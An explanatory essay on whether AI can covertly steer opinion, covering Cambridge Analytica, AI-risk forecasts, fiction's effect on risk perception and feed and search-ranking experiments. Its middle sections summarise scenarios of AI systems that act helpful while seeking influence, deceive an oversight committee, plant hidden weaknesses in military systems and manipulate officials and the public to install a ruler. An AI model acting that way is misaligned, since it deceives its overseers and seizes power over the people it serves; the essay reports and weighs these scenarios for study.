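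In *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (2018), Hersh, a political scientist who studies campaign databases, told the Senate that the firm's strategy had probably been ineffective. Campaign models that predict which voters are black or Hispanic are wrong 25% to 30% of the time, even though names and addresses offer strong clues. Personality is harder to predict. If 10,000 of a city's 100,000 voters are very anxious, and a model classifies 70% of people in each group correctly, it will identify 7,000 of the anxious voters but also mislabel 27,000 of the others as anxious. Almost four in five people who receive the advertisement for anxious voters will therefore not be very anxious.

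These mistakes matter because voters dislike receiving a message meant for someone else. In experiments by Hersh and a colleague, the losses among mistargeted voters often cancelled out the gains among the intended ones. Hersh added that persuasion wears off quickly, and that the firm looked for persuadable voters in the wrong way. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, had defined them as people who would vote but whose choice the campaign didn't know. That definition would include a woman who has voted the same way for 40 years but never told a pollster.

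Hersh stressed that he was very uncertain, since neither Facebook nor the firm had published an experiment showing what effect the advertisements had. He added that Trump's victory didn't prove that they worked, because much else happened during the campaign. Kogan more bluntly called the idea of mind control "science fiction" and his data "entirely ineffective", according to Gizmodo's *Guy Who Gave Cambridge Analytica All That Facebook Data*, though he would look less culpable if he were right.

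According to Hersh, at every election the news media exaggerate what campaign technology can do, because readers find its promise more interesting than its limits, reporters need to explain why the winner won, and consultants want new clients. In 2012, years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, CNN announced in a headline that campaigns "know you better than you know yourself". Doubts about the company have done little to change its reputation, and Open Rights Group's *Bigger than Cambridge Analytica* notes that the company's name has come to stand for a broad range of concerns.

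The data was misused, however weak the persuasion was. Facebook paid a £500,000 fine, and Nix, one of the few people in the affair to face a personal sanction, was banned from acting as a company director for seven years.

### Forecasts of gradual decline

After the 2016 election, researchers began to ask what better technology might do. *The Emerging Risk of Virtual Societal Warfare* (Mazarr, Bauer and colleagues, 2019), a RAND Corporation study for the US Department of Defense, argued that hostile states would go beyond spreading false stories and might also corrupt the databases and algorithms on which businesses and governments depend. For instance, a bank's software might start turning down sound loans. The attackers might only want people to lose confidence in their institutions, without persuading them of anything in particular.

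The study includes three scenarios set in 2024, 2025 and 2026, with titles such as "The Death of Reality". But Mazarr and colleagues acknowledged that scientists poorly understood how populations react to manipulation, so they put research high on their list of responses.

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes forecasts about AI, lists several kinds of tool that could improve: software that analyses which messages work, feeds that select what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that study a person's past conversations and advise someone else on how to win them over. He argues that these tools already exist in weak forms and improve as AI does. They don't need human-level intelligence, and they can learn from millions of conversations, whereas an old-fashioned propagandist had to wait months for a vague impression of what had worked. He expects movements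 to use them both to win converts and to keep their own members faithful. As a result, he argues, society will have fewer and stronger ideologies and will get worse at noticing and solving its problems.

Kokotajlo writes that progress will probably be gradual and slow, that defences will improve too, and that the result will be a deterioration in how societies work out what is true, "but not a massive one". He does not expect mass insanity, and he labels the whole essay as speculation. He gives only a 5% chance that the problem matters more than making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

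Kokotajlo's weakest premise is that public reasoning has got worse over the previous decade or so, despite search engines and Wikipedia. He offers this as an impression rather than a measurement. He also considers whether good arguments will win if every side has equally good tools for making them. He thinks this unlikely, partly because the internet doesn't seem to have worked that way, so he uses the same impression to support both his warning and his doubt that good arguments will win.

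In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two slow routes to disaster. One could happen without anyone plotting it. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure, and it is easier to measure whether a system has persuaded someone than whether it has helped them find out what is true. A society that relies on such systems could gradually score better on what it measures while losing control of its direction.

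Christiano's other route involves systems that seek influence, by which he means power over what happens in the world, whether or not they get it by persuasion. Developers train an AI by searching for a program that scores well, without knowing in detail how it works. A program that sought influence would have good reason to score well, because developers keep and deploy the programs that do. It would behave helpfully as long as that was the best way to gain influence, and tests of its behaviour might not distinguish it from a program that was simply helpful. If society came to depend on many such systems, a crisis could lead them all to stop cooperating at about the same time. The argument depends on how often training would produce such a program, which Christiano could not know.

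Some people who build AI also worry that it could influence society without anyone plotting it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a future in which people rely on AI systems they can't understand, and society drifts in a strange direction "without a drop of malevolence from anyone". Some researchers call a related process gradual disempowerment. Unlike almost all the stories in the previous section, these scenarios have no controller for a hero to expose.

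Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier disputed fears about AI-made falsehoods in their 2023 article *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argued that more false stories would make little difference, because there were already far more than anyone could read, and a small minority who seek them out consume most of them. Better quality would also add little, since people who wanted convincing fakes could already make them. There was limited evidence that tailoring messages to individuals makes them much more persuasive, and the messages would still have to reach those people.

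Hersh's testimony supports the point about demand. He told the senators that people share provocative political material because it feels good, and urged them to worry about the appetite for it as well as the firms that supply it. But the argument from demand applies best to false stories that readers must seek out. A man who asks a chatbot about his pension isn't looking for political persuasion, but that wouldn't protect him if the chatbot slipped some into its answer. Experiments have since measured how much such conversations can change people's views.

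### Taking power quietly

Other scenarios end with one person or one AI in charge. Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, tells such a story in detail for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. It rests on four assumptions:

1. Developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend.
2. Nobody can reliably check which goals a system has.
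3. One company in one country has a commanding lead.
4. The head of that company wants power and takes the opportunity.

Kastner acknowledges a tension between the first two assumptions. If people can't tell which goals an AI has, they will also find it hard to know whether they gave it the right ones. He adds that safety researchers at the leading companies tend to be pessimistic about the first assumption, which he says may well be false.

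The story begins in 2027, when the chief executive of a fictional company called OpenBrain fears that the government will push him aside. He secretly has the company's AI made loyal to him, and each version passes this loyalty on to the next. The government sets up a committee to oversee the company, but the AI exaggerates the risks of seizing control to dissuade the committee's more ambitious members from trying. It also helps persuade officials to merge rival AI projects into OpenBrain's. By late 2028 it is writing speeches for almost every ambitious person in the country, and it writes better ones for the chief executive than for his rivals. It also promotes flattering stories about him on social media. His ally wins the presidency, and the chief executive becomes the real ruler. The public finds out gradually, at a pace the AI chooses to minimize protest.

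Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI systems themselves don't take over. These are considered guesses, and they differ by up to a factor of ten. They cover every way a chief executive might do it, not only persuasion. In this story, the AI uses persuasion but also plants hidden weaknesses in military systems. In an earlier draft, the chief executive took power by a military coup.

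One reader, commenting on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, doubted that quiet manipulation would help so much. The reader guessed that an AI with less political skill than the one in the story could raise the odds of success at most about tenfold, for example from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The reader had low confidence in this guess and admitted not knowing how hard it is to shift the balance of power by manipulating social media.

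An unsigned essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, argues that an AI would not need extraordinary persuasive ability to gain power. A friend of the writer believes in something like an efficient market for power, where so many people seek it that few easy routes should remain, and society will adapt when someone tries a new one. The essay replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained enormous power with merely human abilities. An AI could do the same through human allies, backing several ambitious people and dropping those who made no headway.

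The shortest route in the essay is through the leaders of AI companies. They already expect AI to turn out well, and like anyone else they are biased towards things they helped create. An AI that won over one of them could gain access to the company's chatbot users, perhaps close to a billion people, and to the many organisations that run code its models have written. The essay also cites people who have damaged their lives after becoming obsessed with a chatbot, as evidence that existing systems can take hold of someone's mind.

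Three dictators show that a person can take over a country, but not how often such attempts succeed. The essay admits that most people with these ambitions fail. Backing several allies at once would improve the AI's chances, but each ally it dropped would know something about the plan and might have a grievance. The friend's argument about a society that adapts is therefore stronger than the essay allows.

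In the comments on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one commenter argues that AI should surpass people at mathematics long before persuasion, because evolution has shaped people far more for persuading one another. The same commenter notes that language models already argue well in writing, which counts against this. Another suggests that an AI might not need to be especially clever, because if a few capable people all trusted the same likeable chatbot, it could bring them together and let them do the rest.

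Most of these scenarios also depend on what rivals do. If two candidates have equally persuasive AI systems, each can answer the other, and citizens may have their own AI systems that point out manipulation. Kastner accepts this, so his story needs one company to be well ahead. When rival chief executives send their AI systems to inspect OpenBrain's, the inspection fails only because OpenBrain's system is much more capable.

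Competition is a better defence against one person taking over than against the decline Kokotajlo describes. Each movement could use its tools to keep its own members, and none would gain an advantage, but their members would become harder to reason with. Kokotajlo expects the better tools to go to movements that are already large, because they have more money and data.

### Persuading the public and persuading a few people

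Warnings about hidden influence often confuse the claim that AI could shift the opinions of a whole population with the claim that it could get a few powerful people to do particular things. The word "targeting" adds to the confusion because it can apply to both. Cambridge Analytica targeted its advertisements, but it was trying to sway millions of voters, so its record bears on the first claim. The essay on slightly superhuman persuasion is mainly about the second.

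| | Persuading the public | Persuading a few people |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Winning an election | Getting a minister to dismiss an official |
| Effect needed | Can be small, if it reaches enough people | A particular decision by a particular person |
| Useful evidence | Average effects in large experiments | Cases of people in similar positions, over months |
| Main obstacles | Competing messages, habit, lack of interest | Advisers, rivals, legal limits on the person's power |

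A side losing an election by 50.5% to 49.5% can draw level by winning over one voter in every 200. It doesn't matter which voters they are, so a method that fails with 199 people out of 200 may be good enough. The same method would be almost useless for winning over one particular person, such as the head of the army. Conversely, a swindler who spends a year gaining one person's trust has not shown that he could win an election.

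We can therefore learn little about one claim from evidence about the other. Even if experiments showed that political advertisements barely change votes, the head of an AI company might still take bad advice from an assistant he had trusted for years. Some people's obsession with chatbots shows that a few users can be strongly influenced, but *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* says that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. Someone recruiting followers can take whoever responds, but someone who needs a particular minister's support has to persuade that minister, who may be less suggestible.

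In Kastner's story, the AI uses both kinds of persuasion. It talks committee members out of seizing power and promotes its master to the public. In the discussion of the scenario, Kastner suggested that the AI's nudges could be personal, because a superintelligent AI would learn what moves each individual. A reader objected that much research covers nudging large groups, but nothing explains how an AI would go from that to making a particular person do a particular thing. Kastner may be right about what such an AI could learn, but his suggestion assumes the ability that the reader wanted explained. This would be hard to settle by experiment, because researchers can't randomly assign ministers to months of advice from a manipulative AI.

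## How stories shape judgements of risk

Few people will read a scenario like Kastner's, but most know the Terminator, the killer robot of a film series that began in 1984. Emilia Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies. She recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute first spoke about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it.

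The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* argues that misleading portrayals of AI do harm. The Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held four workshops with a Cambridge research centre in 2017 and 2018, attended by more than 150 experts, including AI researchers, literary scholars and politicians. The report warns that fear of implausible robots could overshadow existing problems, such as biased decisions and lost privacy. It adds that misleading stories can influence policymakers, either directly or through voters who believe them. But some participants thought fear of nuclear power had been partly helpful, because it made reactor builders take safety seriously. These are all expert opinions, as the workshops did not test how any story affected an audience.

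### Memory, absorption and detail

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this habit the availability heuristic. A film can provide an example as memorable as a real event, so someone who can easily picture a robot with a gun may overestimate the danger of armed robots.

People can't remember a machine changing their mind if they never noticed it. The examples they can recall are real cases that someone exposed and stories in which someone usually exposes the influence. Relying on examples that come easily to mind could therefore lead people to underestimate hidden influence and to expect a scandal whenever it happens.

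People also seem to have trouble recognising the AI systems they use every day. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier survey in which most respondents knew that virtual assistants and driverless cars use AI, but did not believe that Google's search engine or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon do, although these ranking systems determine what millions of people see.

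Absorption in a story, which psychologists call transportation, may also shape judgements of risk. Nader and colleagues cite work by Melanie Green and Timothy Brock in which people who were more absorbed in a story were more likely to form beliefs that fitted it. One explanation is that absorbed readers are too busy following events to question them. Stories about hidden influence usually follow someone who discovers it, like Caleb in *Westworld*. Absorption in these stories might make deliberate, powerful manipulation seem plausible and leave viewers confident that they would notice it too. It is unlikely to make them worry about small shifts across a whole population.

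Detail can also mislead, because each added detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less probable. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that, in that year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, which cannot be right, because any future in which both events happen is also one in which relations break off.

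The same thing can happen with a story about AI. Suppose a screenwriter proposes a film about an AI company that secretly swings an election, and we give each step in the plot a made-up probability:

1. Within ten years, the head of an AI company orders its chatbot to favour one candidate (10%).
2. If so, nobody in the company stops it (30%).
3. If so, the chatbot changes who wins (20%).
4. If so, an engineer leaks the order and the whole country finds out (50%).

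The chance of the complete plot is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. The chance of the first three steps, with or without a leak, is 6 in 1,000. Many people would probably still find the version with the engineer more convincing, because it explains how the public would find out.

The 0.3% chance covers only one way AI could change an election. There are many others, including a bias that nobody intended. If twenty mutually exclusive plots each had a 0.3% chance, the chance of one occurring would be 6%. Likewise, Kastner's four assumptions may be unlikely to all be true, but a chief executive could take power in other ways.

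### Treating fiction as a precedent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, described a broader error in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He had noticed that people who discuss AI bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* much as they might bring up a historical case, and reason from the events even though they know they are invented. A real precedent is informative because nobody chose its outcome to please an audience, whereas films about rebellious machines reflect what screenwriters thought would sell.

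Yudkowsky also objects to using a film even just to start a discussion. A debate about whether AI will be like *The Terminator* focuses on one possibility among a great many, and the others get no attention even if everyone agrees that it won't.

For hidden influence, this habit would lead people to expect what the stories have in common, such as a single controller and a dramatic exposure. If investigators found no culprit, people might conclude that there had been no influence. The habit can also make people too sceptical. They might dismiss a warning because it sounds like an episode of *Westworld*, even though appearing in fiction doesn't make a danger less likely.

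### Whether science-fiction fans are more afraid

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, studied whether films affect attitudes to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting films to frighten the public. Young and Carpenter explain in Good Authority that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of the weapons and which of a list of popular films and series they had seen.

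Young and Carpenter found that calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" made no detectable difference to people's opinions of them. Half the sample answered questions about films first, and overall this reminder made no difference either. However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased opposition only among the most devoted fans.

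The films may have made these fans wary, but people who already distrust military technology may also enjoy films that show it as dangerous. The researchers controlled the order of the questions but not what people had watched over the years, so the stronger opposition among fans who had just thought about films is better evidence that the films matter than the fans' wariness alone. Still, a reminder of the films may bring out an attitude that the films didn't create. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words, but they may not have noticed its influence, just as shoppers in the stockings study didn't mention the influence of position.

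Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. Those who thought that entertainment shows AI realistically were more likely to see AI as a possible emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or watches people. Scientific American cites the survey as showing that entertainment strongly shapes people's perceptions of AI, but the survey can't show that, because people who already expect a robot apocalypse will find a film about one realistic. The two answers also overlap, since saying that films portray AI accurately is close to saying that AI can do what it does in films.

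Surveying the same people more than once can at least show whose attitudes changed. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used a representative survey of 1,936 American adults from March 2020 and a follow-up with 1,205 of them that autumn. The survey measured their support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

In the March survey, frequent viewers of science fiction were neither more nor less supportive of AI than other people, after allowing for differences such as age, education and politics. Nor did their attitudes change differently from other people's over the next six months. If people had picked up a lasting fear of AI from films years earlier, it should have shown up in the March survey. One possible reason it didn't is that science fiction also has friendly machines, such as Data in *Star Trek*,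 which may offset the influence of the menacing ones.

Watching science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted support of 2.89 for regular viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for those who rarely watched it. Among regular viewers, it predicted 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends or family and 2.65 for those who seldom did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable, made menacing films seem exaggerated, whereas in conversation people tended to talk about the frightening ones. That is plausible, but they did not record what anyone said. The model explained about 49% of the differences in attitude, of which these combinations added less than one percentage point.

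The March survey also asked what first came to mind when people thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator*, and 13% mentioned a danger. The most common specific dangers were that AI would take over or end the world (56 people), spy on people (39) or take their jobs (38). Secret persuasion was not among the common answers. Most people first thought of something more ordinary, such as robots or computers.

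### Changing the words and pictures

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) included an experiment in the same March survey. Everyone read a short definition of AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read a sentence about AI making people safer and solving the world's problems, a sentence about AI bringing dangers and possibly the end of humanity, both, or neither. They also randomly assigned people to see no picture or to see virtual assistants, real household robots, or film villains (a Terminator and Ultron, the robot enemy in an *Avengers* film).

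The pictures had no detectable effect on their own. Average support for AI was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the frightening one and 2.50 among those who read neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was statistically significant. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence appeared with pictures of virtual assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening sentence appeared with pictures of film villains.

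A film villain may therefore reinforce a warning without being persuasive by itself. But the gap of about half a point is between the highest and lowest of sixteen combinations, and comparing extremes tends to exaggerate an effect. The experiment also measured opinions immediately after a single glance at a picture, so it can't rule out a larger effect from watching many films over twenty years, although that effect should have appeared among the frequent viewers in the same survey.

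Longer texts can raise concern more reliably. In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one risk from AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions described one victim, while others gave statistics about the scale of the harm. All the stories raised concern about AI, and those about a single victim raised it slightly more.

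Readers rated the stories about a single victim as more vivid, and this appeared to account for most of the extra concern. In a caption in their summary, the researchers describe these stories as less vivid. This is almost certainly a mistake, because they plainly state the opposite in the text, and their explanation depends on the single-victim stories being more vivid. Still, readers rated vividness themselves, so some other quality of the stories could have raised both the ratings and the concern.

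The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in an imagined future. The others came from news reports. Warnings about hidden influence are hard to write as stories about a victim. A man whose chatbot has gradually changed his politics may be happy with his new opinions, and he will not tell a reporter that he is a victim.

### Which futures people can describe

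In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or technology. Half took part in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other half in 2024 and 2025. The interviewers asked each student to describe a very bad future with AI and robots, then a very good one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student really expected to happen.

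More than half the students said that the bad future was easier to talk about than the good one. Students described uprisings, machine dictatorships and a world in which people are no longer needed, and about a third of them named a film and assumed that the interviewer would understand. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague. Many described a home in which machines do the housework, which is not very different from the present.

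Fifty of the 60 interviewees brought up science fiction without any prompting. Only eight said that it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had mentioned it spontaneously. They may still be right about themselves, since people can use a film as an illustration without believing it. Films can also influence people who have never watched them. One student told Vicsek and Pinter, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

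Most students did not expect these futures to come true. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, six thought it entirely unrealistic, and most said it exaggerates real problems. Students tended to place its worst scenarios 100 or 200 years away. A few had become more optimistic about AI because the films seemed so negative. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film plot, which is the sceptical version of the error Yudkowsky described.

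In the interviews, students used films to describe bad futures, but films may not be why they found good futures harder to describe. The Royal Society points out that writers have the same difficulty, because a story in which nothing goes wrong is dull. The students may have struggled for the same reason. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who knew little dystopian fiction but many stories about friendly machines. They might start in Japan, where such stories are common. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the West's Terminator with Doraemon, a plump robot cat from Japanese fiction.

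Students in the later interviews relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought using these tools had exposed the films' exaggerations, but others found the films more believable because a machine could already talk so fluently.

### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

Critics of dramatic AI stories often say that they distract people from less dramatic problems. An arts and humanities expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* says that thought experiments about superintelligent AI are vivid and easy to discuss but don't necessarily describe the greatest risk. Hidden influence through ordinary search engines and chatbots could be one of the neglected problems.

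Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

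In the first and third experiments, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table gives the average change among people who read the catastrophe headlines.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
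| AI could cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI could cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would matter (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their results because they tested many hypotheses, and some would appear to succeed by chance. Only the two increases in the first row and the 0.18 in the second remained statistically significant after the adjustment. The fall of 0.42 just missed the usual threshold. It is the one result that supports the critics, but it did not recur in the larger third study. In that study, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

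The experiments make it doubtful that reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. But people can rate as many problems as they like as serious, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether talk of catastrophe affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Hoes herself says only, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

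*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks beyond individuals and finds the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms largely unsupported. Attention to present harms has not fallen as talk of existential risk has increased, and in some cases it has grown. This is evidence against the claim that discussing one subject reduces attention to the other, but it does not rule out that present harms would have received more attention if existential risk had been discussed less.

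### A president and a deceptive AI

These studies concern robots, headlines and attitudes to AI in general, and none gave people a story in which a machine secretly steers what they think. An experiment at the MIT Media Lab comes closer. According to Scientific American, it found that people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange in which the chatbot behaved as they expected. This shows how an expectation can affect a conversation, but not whether fiction creates the expectation or makes people worry more about hidden influence.

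One anecdote concerns President Joe Biden. The Associated Press reported in October 2023 that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film's opening scene, the villain, an AI called the Entity, tricks a submarine's crew into firing at an enemy that isn't there, and their own torpedo sinks them. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if the president had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that October.

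Surveys of the public can't show whether a film influenced one president, so their weak results don't rule it out. But Biden had other reasons for concern. Reed said Biden had also seen fake images of himself and his dog, and heard how software can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. His administration had already obtained safety commitments from seven AI companies in July, the month the film opened in cinemas.

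## Feeds and search results that decide what people see

Ranking algorithms select much of what people read on Facebook, X and search engines. Researchers have tested whether changing the order of what people see affects their votes, moods and political opinions.

### How a feed puts posts in order

Facebook users' friends usually post more than one person can read, so the site leaves some of it out. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, explain that a ranking algorithm makes the choice, and that Facebook keeps revising it to show people what they will find most relevant and engaging. Platforms differ in the details, but a typical feed repeats six steps:

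1. The program collects candidates, meaning posts it could show. They come from accounts the person follows and often from strangers.
2. For each candidate, a model that has learned from past behaviour estimates how likely this person is to like it, reply to it or share it.
3. The program multiplies each estimate by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals.
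4. The person sees the top of the list and at some point stops scrolling.
5. The program records what the person liked, shared or ignored, and whom they started to follow.
6. The company retrains the model on these records, which changes the next round of estimates.

The last two steps could make a feed more and more one-sided. When someone likes a post that fits their politics, the program counts the like as a success and shows them more posts like it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) call this loop a hypothesis because studies of it have had mixed results.

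The weights in the third step matter a great deal. Suppose any of three posts could appear at the top of a man's feed. A like counts as 1, and the company is deciding whether a reply should count as 1 or 5.

| Post | Chance he likes it | Chance he replies | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 20 + 2 = 22 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
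| A report on the city budget | 12% | 4% | 12 + 4 = 16 | 12 + 20 = 32 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 5% | 9% | 5 + 9 = 14 | 5 + 45 = 50 |

With the lower weight, the photo ranks first and the insult last. The higher weight reverses the order. The insult ranks first once a reply counts for more than about 2.1 likes. The posts and the man's tastes are the same in both cases. The engineer who raised the weight may only have wanted people to talk to each other more.

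The man can't see any of this on his screen. If the photo drops below the point where he stops scrolling, it looks to him as if his friend posted nothing. He could find it on the friend's page, but he has no reason to look. He would need the list of candidates to know everything the feed had left out, and their scores to know why.

### Search results that favour a candidate

Search engines also rank what they find, and few people go far down the list. In one analysis of about 300 million clicks, 32.5% were on the first result and 91.5% were on the first page. *America's Digital Shield*, Epstein's 2023 testimony to the US Senate, reprints the 2015 paper in which he and Ronald Robertson tested whether the order of results could change votes.

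Three laboratory experiments in San Diego had 102 participants each, and a later online experiment had 2,100 from all 50 states. The American participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election, and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on a mock search engine with 30 real results. Everyone could open the same pages, but the order differed. One group saw pages favoring Gillard first, another saw pages favoring Abbott first, and a third got a balanced order. Everyone then voted again.

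In the online experiment, 701 of the 1,400 people in the two biased groups chose the favoured candidate before searching, and 961 did afterwards. Epstein and Robertson call this a shift of 37.1%, because the extra 260 votes are 37.1% of 701. Support among all 1,400 people rose from 50.1% to 68.6%, or 18.6 percentage points. That is half the increase a reader might infer from "37.1%", but it is still a large effect for a few minutes of reading.

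Few people noticed the bias. Participants counted as aware of it only if they ticked a box saying that something about the rankings bothered them and then mentioned bias in their own words. In the first laboratory experiment, 25% of those who saw biased rankings did. The researchers then disguised the bias by swapping one result near the top with one near the bottom. When the lower result was moved up to fourth place, 15% noticed the bias, and when it was moved to third, nobody did. Online, with the swap in third place, 8.6% noticed. Epstein says that only 0.5% did in a later experiment with more than 2,000 undecided voters during India's 2014 election. A direct question would probably have raised all these rates, but the researchers avoided one because it might have suggested bias to participants.

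Noticing the bias seemed to give people little protection from it. Among the 120 online participants who spotted it, votes for the favoured candidate rose by 45.0%, compared with 36.3% among the rest. With only 120 people in the first group, the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication, repeats the finding that those who recognised the bias shifted further. But people who noticed may also have read the results more closely than others, so this is weak evidence that awareness made the effect stronger.

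The basic effect has been replicated. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment as part of a project with 3,600 people in 39 countries and found a shift of 39.0%, again counted as a share of the favoured candidate's original votes. But most of the American participants did not know the Australian candidates. The shift was 19.3% among the few who said they knew them well and 38.7% among those who did not. The experiment also used a much more one-sided order of results than a search engine would produce by accident. The findings show what a search company could do to uninformed voters if it wanted to, but finding out whether one does would take an audit.

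### Facebook's undisclosed experiment on emotion

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. Kramer and colleagues wanted to know whether emotions spread through what friends post. The program randomly left out posts containing a positive word from some people's feeds and posts containing a negative word from others'. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out on a given visit, depending on the person. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The missing posts stayed on the friends' own pages.

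People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own, by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Their use of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the use of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the use of positive words rose by 0.06. The average participant wrote fewer than 200 words that week, so the drop in positive words comes to about one word for every five or six people. No one could have noticed that in their own writing, and the researchers could detect it only because the experiment was so large.

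Kramer and colleagues argue that even an effect this small matters on Facebook's scale, where it would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The arithmetic is right, but counting words doesn't show whether people felt worse or just matched the tone of what they had read. The researchers doubt that simple imitation explains everything, because people who saw fewer gloomy posts also wrote more cheerfully. But removing gloomy posts makes a feed more cheerful overall, so people might have been imitating that tone.

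Facebook's users learned about the experiment more than two years later, when the researchers published it. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* lists the two main complaints, that nobody had agreed to take part beyond accepting the site's terms of service and that the study had no meaningful outside ethical review. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), replied that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but he was concerned that it might not have fully respected the principle of informed consent. The scandal was about the concealment, since the experiment had barely changed the words people wrote.

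### A chronological feed during the 2020 election

For the 2020 US election, academics worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, this time with the participants' consent. Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and left others with the usual algorithm for three months. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and hostility towards the other side did not detectably change.

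Critics have since questioned whether that comparison used Facebook's normal algorithm. Around the election, while the experiment was running, Facebook changed how it ranked posts as part of its emergency measures against misinformation. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that these changes affected the results. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithm showed people less from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did. If the emergency measures were responsible, Facebook's ordinary algorithm might not have had that advantage.

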